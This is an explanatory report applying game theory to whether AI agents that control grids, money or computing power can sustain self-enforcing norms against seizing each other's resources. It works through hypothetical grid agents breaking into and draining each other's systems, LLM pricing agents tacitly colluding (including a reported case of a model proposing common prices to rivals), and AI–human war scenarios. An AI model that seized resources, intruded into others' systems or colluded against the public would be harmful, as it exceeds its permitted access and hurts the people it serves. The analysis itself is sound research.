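# When AI agents that control important resources can sustain norms of restraint

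## What a self-enforcing norm of restraint is

A norm of restraint is a shared expectation within a group that members will not seize what others control, even when they can, and that the rest will sanction any member who does. To seize something is to take or disable it, whether by force, fraud or intrusion. A sanction is anything the others do to make the seizer worse off, from refusing to trade to attacking. The group here consists of AI agents that control money, computing power, infrastructure or weapons. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting over many steps. The norm is self-enforcing when there is no outside enforcer and no agent gains by breaking it, given what the others will do.

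In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked how people could come to leave one another's possessions alone without a government to make them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his answer was that they follow a convention, which each person keeps because he sees that doing so serves him as long as the others keep it too. This requires no contract and no central authority to supervise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, later made this idea precise, and researchers now apply the same tools to AI. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable.

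### Agents that hold something worth taking

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes intelligent agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on their own for a time to achieve goals. According to the paper, no existing software agent sets its goals without some overall goal from its developers. An AI agent therefore has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and it "gains" when something serves the goal it pursues. The argument does not require the agent to want things as a person does.

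High-frequency trading programs already control resources in financial markets, where they commit large sums faster than a human supervisor can follow. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency traders played a major role. The losses arose from the way the traders' orders interacted. No program took over what another held, so the crash is a better example of controlling resources than of seizing them.

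Seizure could arise in a hypothetical case where two AI agents each run one region's electricity grid, including its batteries. Each has found a way into the other's control system, and in a cold week either could drain the other's stored power for its own customers. No regulator can react in time. The setting is fairly plausible. Darius and colleagues use an AI-driven smart grid, a power network that software keeps in balance, as a main scenario because a mistake there could black out a whole society. Whether the two agents leave each other's batteries alone depends on what each expects the other to do.

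### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of such expectations in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want to match their actions and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to dine together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet at either restaurant and 0 if they don't meet.

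A regularity in how a population behaves in such a recurring situation is a convention, on Lewis's definition, when five things hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would have preferred general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, had all but one been following that instead.

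All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a self-enforcing norm because drivers follow it without threats from an authority, since anyone who drives on the left while others drive on the right is likely to crash.

Restraint fits most of this but strains the fourth condition. A driver has no wish to be the one exception on the road, whereas an agent that expects all the others to keep their hands off may very much like to be the exception. The economist Robert Sugden raised a version of this objection about property. Two parties want the same item, and each follows the rule "fight if you already hold it, yield if you do not". The rule can sustain itself, yet it fails Lewis's test, because each party would rather see the other yield every time. (A fight must cost the intruder more than yielding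 does. In the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints for this game, fighting leaves each side with ½ and yielding leaves 0, so an intruder would in fact fight.)

Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms handles the temptation better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes it, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation, that enough others follow the norm. The other is a normative expectation, that enough others expect them to follow it and may sanction them if they do not. If people lose either belief, they can lose the preference too. The entry gives the example of a large band of thieves moving into an honest community. In time people stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest, so the norm disappears.

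This conditional character separates a norm from two other sources of the same good behaviour. The first is the legal rule, which Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* is explicit, made by the state and backed by formal penalties. If both grid agents hold back only because a regulator would switch off an offender, their restraint lasts exactly as long as the regulator can do so.

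A disposition trained into one agent also differs from a self-enforcing norm. Developers might train a grid agent never to enter another operator's systems. Such an agent resembles a person with what Bicchieri calls a moral norm, an unconditional commitment for which "the others did it too" is no excuse. It would go on restraining itself while a neighbouring agent drained its batteries, whereas a self-enforcing norm would lapse at that point. But self-enforcing norms can hold among agents whose training nobody trusts, which is why this report examines them.

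The distinction between norms and dispositions is not completely sharp, because training can change what an agent counts as a gain, and so change the situation in which norms operate. Bicchieri also stresses that people mostly follow norms as default rules, without calculating. The calculations below show when keeping a norm is rational, but they do not describe what happens inside a person or machine that keeps one.

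### Why seizure wins in a single round

In this game, the two grid agents, A and B, each choose once whether to restrain or seize. They choose at the same time, neither knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A seizes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by seizing. If B seizes, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by seizing. A does better by seizing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both seize and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by showing restraint.

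This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Mutual restraint would be better for both agents, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by changing its own choice. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

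A norm of restraint must therefore change the payoffs in this table, not just add good intentions to them. According to Bicchieri, a norm is never an equilibrium of the original game. Once the norm exists, it turns that game into another one with different payoffs. For people, part of the change may come from regarding others' expectations as legitimate. An AI agent may not regard them that way, in which case the change must come from sanctions or from some other fact about the situation.

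### When restraint is already an equilibrium

Suppose a sanction reduces a lone seizer's payoff from 5 to 2, while the other numbers stay the same.

| | B restrains | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A seizes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its counterpart restrains, an agent now does best by restraining too, which yields 3 rather than 2. If its counterpart seizes, the agent still does best by seizing, which yields 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but mutual seizure remains one too. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

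The good equilibrium requires trust. Let *r* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. A's expected payoff is 3*r* from restraint and 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r* from seizure, so restraint is better only if *r* is above one half. If the victim of a lone seizure ends up at −2 instead of 0, perhaps because its grid collapses along with its batteries, the threshold rises to three quarters. A would then seize against a partner it thought 70% likely to restrain, even though A would much prefer that both restrain and B may feel the same.

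The threshold is also three-quarters in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), where a hare is worth 3, a share of the deer is worth 4, and a lone deer hunter gets nothing. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to hunt deer or hare will therefore chase the hare. Skyrms agrees with Hume that cooperation is harder in larger groups if the hunt needs everyone. With ten partners, each independently 90% likely to stay at his post, the chance that all ten stay is about 35%.

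Clifton distinguishes two quantities that determine which of the two games agents face. "Greed" is what an agent gains by seizing, rather than restraining, when its partner restrains. "Fear" is what it saves by seizing, rather than restraining, when its partner seizes. Fear is 1 in both tables, but greed is 2 in the first and −1 in the second. Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium of a single round only if greed is not positive. When it isn't, the trust required is fear / (fear − greed), which is 1/2 in the second table and 3/4 if the victim ends at −2.

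These quantities depend on practical details. Money is worth as much to a thief as to its owner, which keeps greed high. A control system that breaks during a takeover, or that needs the cooperation of the people who run it, is worth less to whoever captures it. Sanctions and the expense of an attack also lower greed, and backup systems that let a victim recover lower fear. Skyrms shows that the prospect of meeting again can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

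Agents' goals also matter, but making them similar helps less than one might hope. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower level determines the overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level. If they tie, they split the bonus. When both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its partner then has reason to drop to 5, and the undercutting continues until both reach the only equilibrium, where they pick 0 and get 2 each. The bonus is large relative to the scale here, so the agents' goals are not very close, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels brings the goals as close to perfect alignment as one likes.

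### Threats worth carrying out

The second table is based on the assumption that a sanction would follow a seizure. In practice, someone has to impose the sanction after the damage is done, and doing so may leave them worse off.

The payoffs are the same as in the original game, but the agents now move in turn. A moves first and restrains. B can then restrain too, which gives each agent 3, or seize A's batteries, which gives B 5 and A 0. If B seizes, A can accept the loss or strike back, which lowers B's payoff to 1 and A's to −1. A announces that it will strike back. If B believes this, it expects 3 from restraint and 1 from seizing, so it restrains, and A never has to strike back. Neither agent could gain by changing only its own strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

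However, it depends on a bluff. Once B has seized, A gets 0 if it accepts the loss and −1 if it strikes back, so an agent that cares only about these payoffs will accept the loss. B can work this out in advance, so it seizes.

For this reason game theorists often require more than a Nash equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if every agent follows its strategy. A threat is credible by this standard if, when the time comes, the agent that made it does at least as well by carrying it out as by not doing so. If striking back also let A recover 2 units of power, A would finish with 1 instead of 0, and B would have reason to believe the announcement.

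Promises have the same weakness. Clifton borrows the political scientist James Fearon's list of reasons why rational parties might fight even though fighting wastes what they are fighting over. One reason is that they cannot credibly commit to the terms of a peaceful settlement. If an agent promises today not to seize a resource but will have every reason to seize it tomorrow, its neighbour cannot rely on the promise.

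### Who is outside the table

The payoffs above are only those of A and B. A norm can be stable and good for everyone who keeps it, yet harm other people. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of firms that set prices with AI. The public wants those firms to compete, and cooperation between their pricing algorithms is collusion. Darius and colleagues examine tacit collusion, which is collusion without explicit agreement, in the energy market of their smart-grid scenario. Bicchieri observes that human norms, too, sometimes help one group exclude another and keep vital resources for itself. She adds that a norm can persist even when all its followers would benefit from a different arrangement, and gives honour killing as an example.

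After learning to leave each other's batteries alone, the two grid agents might also avoid competing for each other's customers. Households in both regions would then pay more for electricity.

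## How repeated interaction makes restraint pay

Agents that control neighbouring electricity grids interact repeatedly, so if agent A drains B's batteries this week, B can respond the next. The easiest response to analyse is a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, in which an agent shows restraint until somebody seizes, then seizes in every period from then on. An agent facing this strategy has to weigh a large gain in one week against the other agent's seizures in every week that follows.

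The discount factor, δ, determines how much those later weeks count. It is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the weight an agent gives to next week compared with this week, and it includes the chance that the relationship will still exist by then. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next week counts as 2.7 today, and the same payoff a week later counts as 2.43.

### How patient the agents must be

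The payoffs are still those of the original table: 3 each for mutual restraint, 5 for a lone seizer and 0 for its victim, and 1 each when both seize. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that seizes gets 5 at once and 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

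With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and seizure 14, so the agent holds back. With δ = 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and seizure about 5.4, so the agent seizes. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold in general form for two sellers who could undercut each other. Both sellers must meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

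The threat behind grim trigger is credible because, once each agent expects the other to seize, seizing yields 1 and restraint yields 0, so carrying out the punishment is in each agent's own interest. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the threat behind the better-known strategy tit for tat, which starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move, is not credible in this way. In the grid example, tit for tat deters seizure only if δ is at least 2/3. But if δ is above 2/3, the victim of a first seizure does better to let it pass than to retaliate and start an endless alternation between payoffs of 5 and 0.

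Below one half, no punishment in this table can sustain permanent restraint. An agent can get at least 1 per period by seizing, whatever the other does, and grim trigger already limits it to 1, so a harsher punishment is impossible.

### When the victim cannot tell who did it

So far B has noticed every seizure and known who was responsible. Let *q* be the attribution probability, the chance that the victim detects a seizure and traces it to the agent that made it. A seizure still gains the seizer 2 immediately. It now costs the seizer 2 in each later period only with probability *q*, so the expected loss is 2*q*δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays when this loss is at least 2, which gives

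δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

For restraint to pay, δ must be at least 0.67 if the victim traces half of all seizures, and at least 0.91 if it traces one in ten. Keppo and colleagues reach the same condition for sellers with imperfect data about each other's prices, assuming that the data never indicate a violation when both sellers have behaved.

That assumption is hard to reconcile with a low *q*. If B's batteries ran empty only when A drained them, B would know at once that A was responsible. B can fail to recognise a theft only if other things, such as a faulty sensor or an outside intruder, cause similar losses, and in that case B will sometimes blame A for a loss that A did not cause.

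Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) analysed this problem for a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more, or just that demand was weak. In their model the firms respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war of fixed length and then go back to cooperating. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and all the firms know this, but they still fight the price war because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

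Suppose the grid agents' alarm sounds with probability *q* after a seizure and with probability *f* in a period when both agents showed restraint. With grim trigger, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*f*).

| Chance that the alarm sounds after a seizure (*q*) | Smallest δ with no false alarms | Smallest δ with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
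| 10% | 0.91 | none below 1 |

In the last row, seizing raises the chance of an alarm too little for grim trigger to deter it, however patient the agents are.

False alarms also make permanent punishment very wasteful. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each period, two agents that never seize anything have about an 8% chance of still cooperating after 50 periods. With δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, grim trigger gives each agent the equivalent of 2.38 per period, compared with 3 if there were no false alarms. Punishing for four periods and then returning to restraint raises this to 2.73 and still deters seizure, but three periods would be too few. Less patient agents need longer punishments. At δ = 0.72, the same alarm would require eleven periods.

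### What the folk theorem covers

Grim trigger and the four-period punishment are two of the many strategies that patient agents could follow in equilibrium. Game theorists knew informally for years that repetition can sustain almost any outcome, which is why the result is called the "folk theorem". Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) proved a version in which the threats are also credible. They showed that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can yield any average payoffs the parties could produce by some pattern of play, as long as each party gets more than the worst the others could hold it to and δ is close enough to 1.

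The theorem applies only if there is no known last period and the parties can observe what the others have done. With three or more parties, it must also be possible to make one of them worse off without making the others worse off in proportion. Otherwise the group cannot single out an offender or reward those who punish it.

In the grid example the worst payoff is 1, so the theorem covers mutual restraint at 3 each. It also covers a much less attractive arrangement where A drains B's batteries every second week, B never touches A's, and both switch to permanent seizure if either breaks the pattern. A averages about 4 and B about 1.5. B does best to accept this once δ is above roughly 0.85. Permanent mutual seizure is also an equilibrium at every value of δ.

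The theorem therefore cannot predict whether agents will show restraint. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call it an existence theory rather than a selection theory. It describes the outcomes that agents could sustain, but not which one they will reach. That depends partly on what each agent expects the others to find obvious, the subject of the next section, and partly on how the agents learn.

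The theorem also doesn't guarantee that restraint will weaken gradually as conditions get worse. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer (2015) in which news of a betrayal spreads through a social network, so the victim's contacts may also turn on the offender. As the parameters change little by little, the largest group that can sustain cooperation jumps from everyone to no one.

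### Harsher punishments, and the temptation to call them off

Agents that are too impatient for grim trigger to work might still restrain themselves if an offence could bring a punishment worse than mutual seizure. Dilip Abreu (1988) worked out how severe a credible punishment can be. His solution specifies a punishment for each party and imposes it whenever that party deviates, including by refusing to take part in a punishment already under way.

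Suppose the grid agents can also damage each other's equipment. If both attack, each gets −4. If only one does, its target gets −3 and the attacker gets −1. After any seizure, both agents must attack for one period and then return to restraint. If either refuses, the attack period starts over. An agent that seizes gains 2 now and loses 7 in the next period, since it gets −4 instead of 3. Restraint requires only 7δ ≥ 2, or δ of at least 0.29. Taking part in the attack is rational for any δ above 1/7, because refusing gains 1 now but delays the return to cooperation. The agents need less patience than under grim trigger, and the punishment lasts only one period, but a false alarm now leads them to damage each other's equipment.

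Both punishments have a weakness that Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin (1989) examined. After a seizure, A and B would both do better by agreeing to forget the offence and go back to 3 each than by carrying out the punishment. If they can talk, they have good reason to agree to this, and an agent that expects such an agreement has little to fear from seizing.

A punishment can survive renegotiation if the victim gains from it. For instance, after seizing, A might have to leave its own batteries open for one period while B takes from them, after which both return to restraint. B gets 5 in that period, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. A accepts the loss because refusing would only postpone the return to 3. One period of this punishment deters seizure if δ is at least 2/3, and two periods work if δ is at least about 0.58. Both thresholds are higher than grim trigger's 0.5, so the agents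 must be more patient for their arrangement to survive renegotiation. The scheme also requires the offender to have something left to give up and the victim to be able to take it.

### A known last round

If both agents know that they will deal with each other for exactly ten weeks, neither has a reason to show restraint. In week ten, no later weeks remain in which to retaliate, so both seize the resource. In week nine, both know that the other will seize it in week ten whatever happens, so threatening to do so deters no one, and both seize it then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to week one. It holds for a game of any fixed length, as long as both agents know when it ends.

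People do not play this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that human cooperation in such games typically declines over the rounds, to 10–20% in the last one. Affonso had 25 language models play a range of games and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. In the ten-round cooperation games, which include a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the grid example, models from different developers behaved very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

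Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is more worrying for a norm of restraint, because a partner who had watched nine rounds of good behaviour would have had no warning of the defection. It resembles a theoretical equilibrium in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. Claude's pattern looks more like a disposition than a response to incentives, though Affonso notes that these models may not have applied the backward reasoning. Each of these frontier models played only once per condition and only against pre-programmed opponents, so the comparison does not show how two of them would treat each other.

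The unravelling argument works backward from a known last round, so it doesn't apply when players don't know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played the same prisoner's dilemma without knowing when it would end and cooperated 89–95% of the time through round 15. They could also send each other messages, which may have increased cooperation.

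### What sets δ for an AI agent

For a person, δ reflects impatience and mortality. An AI agent need not be impatient, but its relationships can end in ways that human ones don't.

An agent's patience depends partly on the time horizon of its goal. If a grid agent's task is to get its region through this winter, nothing after March counts towards its goal, and it knows that the last cold week is the final round. An agent tasked with serving the region's customers for as long as the utility exists has a horizon closer to the company's. The principal therefore partly chooses how patient the agent is. In their experiments, Keppo and colleagues set the discount factor as a number in the prompt.

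A small, constant risk of shutdown lowers δ slightly, while a shutdown date fixed in advance creates a last round. An operator that announces when it will retire an agent may therefore weaken both that agent's reason for restraint and its neighbours' reasons for restraint towards it.

Replacement by a successor is harder to classify. Clifton lists the ability to create successor agents among the features of machine intelligence that may change how such systems interact. If the outgoing agent cares about the results its successor will pursue, replacement need not lower δ, as long as the neighbours hold the successor to account for what its predecessor did. If they don't, the outgoing agent can seize in the last week before an upgrade without its successor being punished. If the outgoing agent cares only about what it achieves itself, replacement is equivalent to shutdown.

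Suppose an agent would otherwise give next week a weight of 0.99, but faces each week a 2% risk of shutdown and a 4% risk of replacement by a successor whose results it does not count. Its δ is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 0.93. With no false alarms, that is enough to sustain restraint even if its neighbour traces only 8% of seizures. If the weekly risk of replacement rises to 25%, or about one new version a month, δ falls to 0.73 and the neighbour must trace at least 38%.

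The neighbours also need some idea of what the successor will do, and past versions may be a poor guide. Affonso found that cooperation rates fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for the later GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Fast reactions favour restraint. If B can detect a theft and respond within an hour, the relevant period is an hour, and the relationship is unlikely to end in that time. But this helps only if the seizer cannot take everything within the hour.

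Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to how long a match is likely to last. Their tournaments used the grid example's payoffs and mixed the models with classic strategies such as grim trigger and tit for tat. The prompt gave each model the chance that the match would end after any round. For an agent that cares only about its total score, chances of 10%, 25% and 75% correspond to δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and only the last is below one half. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85% of its moves when the chance of ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25% and 2% when it was 75%, as the theory suggests it should. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88%, 87% and 96%. In the 75% condition, it kept cooperating with opponents that exploited it until the tournament's selection rule eliminated it. The researchers ran each condition only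 once, on models that are now old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the contrast between the two models is large enough to take seriously.

### Pricing algorithms

The largest body of evidence on machines and repeated games concerns pricing. Sellers who all charge a high price earn more than sellers who compete, yet each could gain for a while by undercutting the rest. Keeping the price high corresponds to restraint, and undercutting corresponds to seizure.

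A study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) set off much of this research. It used Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and update it by trial and error. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that two of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price, much as forgiving punishments require.

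These programs needed a lot of training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists long training as one of the barriers to using them in real markets. Keppo and colleagues considered their own programs fully trained only once the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the high prices, because programs that stop experimenting too early can get stuck at a high price without having learned to avoid retaliation.

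Learning programs do not generally collude, either. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without one particular algorithm.

Language models can refrain from undercutting each other without first being trained in the market. Keppo and colleagues put two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in a simulated market for up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs per condition. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that would maximise joint profit was about $1.92. Patient agents, told to use a discount factor of δ = 0.95, settled at $1.80 on average, a premium of 22% over the competitive price. Impatient agents, told to use δ = 0, settled at $1.47. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the premium fell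 to 10%. The premium fell to 7% when only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices, which fits the prediction that poor monitoring undermines restraint. The premium also varied with the number of sellers, at 36% with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

The prices differed in the direction the theory predicts, but the agents may not have been following its logic. When the researchers repeated the main conditions with GPT-5-mini, the patient pair charged $2.31, well above the most profitable joint price, and the impatient pair charged $1.05, far below the competitive one. Neither price makes sense for an agent that maximises profit. An instruction to avoid collusion also brought the patient pair's price down to $1.04.

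Lee tested more directly whether the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, by looking at how agents respond to undercutting. Four sellers, each run by an inexpensive model, set prices for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each mix of models. Lee measured profit on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. All-Claude Haiku 4.5 markets averaged 0.79 and all-Gemini markets 0.72, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano, whose prices drifted too high to be profitable. But after the first 30 periods, Claude lowered its own price in response to only 18% of new undercuts, and Gemini to only 22%.

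This restraint looks more like a habit that few agents tested than an equilibrium backed by threats. An agent that persistently undercut the others might have profited. However, Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, and a seller could reasonably ignore a one-cent cut, so the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large one.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models that saw the full record of past prices and chose one price per period kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that saw a summary of past results and chose the probability of charging each price over the next 25 periods drifted towards the competitive price.

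Agents that can talk to each other may not need tacit signals. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents in a simulated vending-machine business.

### How close this comes to seizure

The two kinds of restraint involve similar incentives. In Lee's market, a seller that drops its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, but would earn only 0.08 once the others compete. With these numbers, the threshold formula gives a minimum δ of about 0.54, almost the same as in the grid example.

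The circumstances are much less alike. Sellers can usually see one another's prices, while an agent that breaks into a control system will try to hide it, so *q* is likely to be lower. A seller can also test a rival's reaction by cutting its price by one cent and reversing the cut a period later, but many seizures have no small, reversible version. An undercut seller keeps its shop and can cut its own price next time, whereas an agent that has lost its batteries or computing power may be unable to respond.

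The trading simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes somewhat closer. In it, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 barter for goods that they need but cannot produce. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompts tell the agents that they owe each other no loyalty. The most effective arrangement tested was mediation, in which agents may hand a trade to a neutral party to carry out. When the researchers added saboteurs, the strongest attack reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse. However, the simulation software acts as the mediator, and grid agents without a common authority would have no equivalent. A cheated trader can also produce new goods in the next round and refuse to deal with the thief again. All the thresholds above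 depend on the victim keeping some such ability to respond.

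## Focal points and the choice of which line to keep

Patient grid agents could sustain a rule of never drawing on each other's batteries. They could equally sustain a rule that lets either take up to a tenth of the other's charge in a cold week, or one that allows taking only when a hospital would otherwise lose power. But if A follows the one-tenth rule while B expects no taking, A will take some of B's charge in good faith and B will retaliate. So the agents have to expect the same rule as well as be willing to hold back. Game theorists call the question of how they come to expect the same rule the equilibrium selection problem.

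The economist Thomas Schelling proposed an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He had asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. He recalled in an interview with the Richmond Fed that many of them were students, and that a large share chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Many also settled on noon, according to the American Economic Association, which calls the survey informal.

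Any other place would have worked equally well if both people had gone there. The students chose the station because each expected the others to think of it, which makes it a focal point. Schelling attributed the choice to local experience, since most students in New England attended single-sex colleges and couples often met in New York. People without that experience might have picked somewhere else.

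### Why "none" is firmer than "only small ones"

Schelling applied the same idea to war. Two enemies may both prefer a limited war to an unlimited one but have to find the limit without negotiating. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* collects many of Schelling's examples of such limits, including rivers, shorelines, national borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional explosives. If an army stops at a shoreline, its enemy can recognise the shoreline as a limit, but if it stops halfway across an island, the enemy has no reason to think it won't go another mile.

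"No nuclear weapons" stands out as a limit, as the shoreline does. A rule that allowed only small ones would need a maximum size, and no size stands out. A side that tolerates one kiloton can't be confident that its enemy will stop there. Both sides would also have to estimate the size of each explosion in the middle of a war and reach the same answer. The smallest nuclear warheads ever built were about as powerful as the largest conventional bombs, so damage alone doesn't explain where the line falls. In Schelling's view, the line holds because everyone treats nuclear weapons as different and knows that others do too. Every war fought without them strengthens that expectation.

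A usable line has a sharp break between keeping it and crossing it. Both sides can see when someone crosses it, have precedents for treating it as a limit, and can apply it without precise measurement.

### Candidate lines for AI agents

Four rules that AI agents might adopt do unevenly on these tests.

| Line | Sharp break | Visible to both sides | Precedent | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
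| Never take another's computing power | Yes for whole machines, less so in shared data centres | Usually to the owner | Law on theft and computer misuse | Usage records |
| Never enter another's systems without permission | Yes, if permission is explicit | Only if the owner detects the entry | Computer-crime law since the 1980s | Little |
| Obey existing property law | Yes for plain ownership | Often, through registers and accounts | Centuries of it | Little in clear cases, a court in the rest |
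| Make no more than a set number of copies of itself | No | Hardly | Almost none | An exact count |

Of the norms on this list, the limit on copies is most like a rule that allows "only small ones," because its threshold is arbitrary. If the limit is 100, nothing distinguishes the hundredth copy from the hundred-and-first. Agents would also have to agree on whether backups and smaller models that imitate the original count as copies. A ban on all copying would be clearer, but it would rule out backups, which most operators want.

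Property law has by far the most precedent and also covers parties too weak to retaliate. Its clear cases would make good focal points. For example, the batteries on B's side of the border belong to B's utility. Difficult cases need a judge, which agents with no authority above them lack.

The rule against taking computing power is simple but narrow, since it doesn't protect batteries or money. The rule against unauthorised access covers more, because most ways of seizing a digital resource begin with a break-in. But two AI agents can disagree about what counts as "unauthorised", as even judges with decades of precedent have. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The lower courts had treated this as a crime under the federal computer-misuse statute, but the US Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to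 three.

### Two readings of one line

The grid agents might both accept "no unauthorised access" and still end up in conflict. A connects every hour to a maintenance port on B's battery controllers and reads the batteries' charge to improve its forecasts. The port has no password, which A takes as permission. B understands the rule to mean that nobody may connect to its controllers without an invitation.

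B finds the connections in its logs, traces them to A and drains A's batteries as a sanction. A believes it has kept the norm, so it interprets the sanction as an unprovoked seizure. If both follow grim trigger with the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, then from the week of the sanction onwards A's discounted payoffs total 9 and B's total 14, whereas continued restraint would have given each of them 30.

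Better monitoring would not have prevented the conflict, because B detected the connection and attributed it correctly. The agents disagree only about whether it was a violation. Shorter punishments help only partly. Each agent sincerely believes the other started it, so if each answers a seizure with a single week of seizing, each sees the other's answer as a new offence and they take turns indefinitely. This alternation is worth about 24 to A and 26 to B.

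Language models may not give each other much benefit of the doubt. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time in the round after an opponent had defected, and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%. Defection was unambiguous in those games, though, so the same models might be more lenient about an ambiguous act.

A cruder line, such as "no connection of any kind without an invitation", would have prevented the quarrel because it leaves little to interpret, but A would have lost its better forecasts. The firmest lines often forbid some harmless things because allowing them would leave more to interpret.

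### Whether humans and AIs share focal points

Goldstein, a philosopher, argues that lines of this kind will be scarce between humans and AI systems. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So limiting the war is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks its enemy is at least 50% likely to do the same. Precedent and symmetry help give human armies that confidence in each other.

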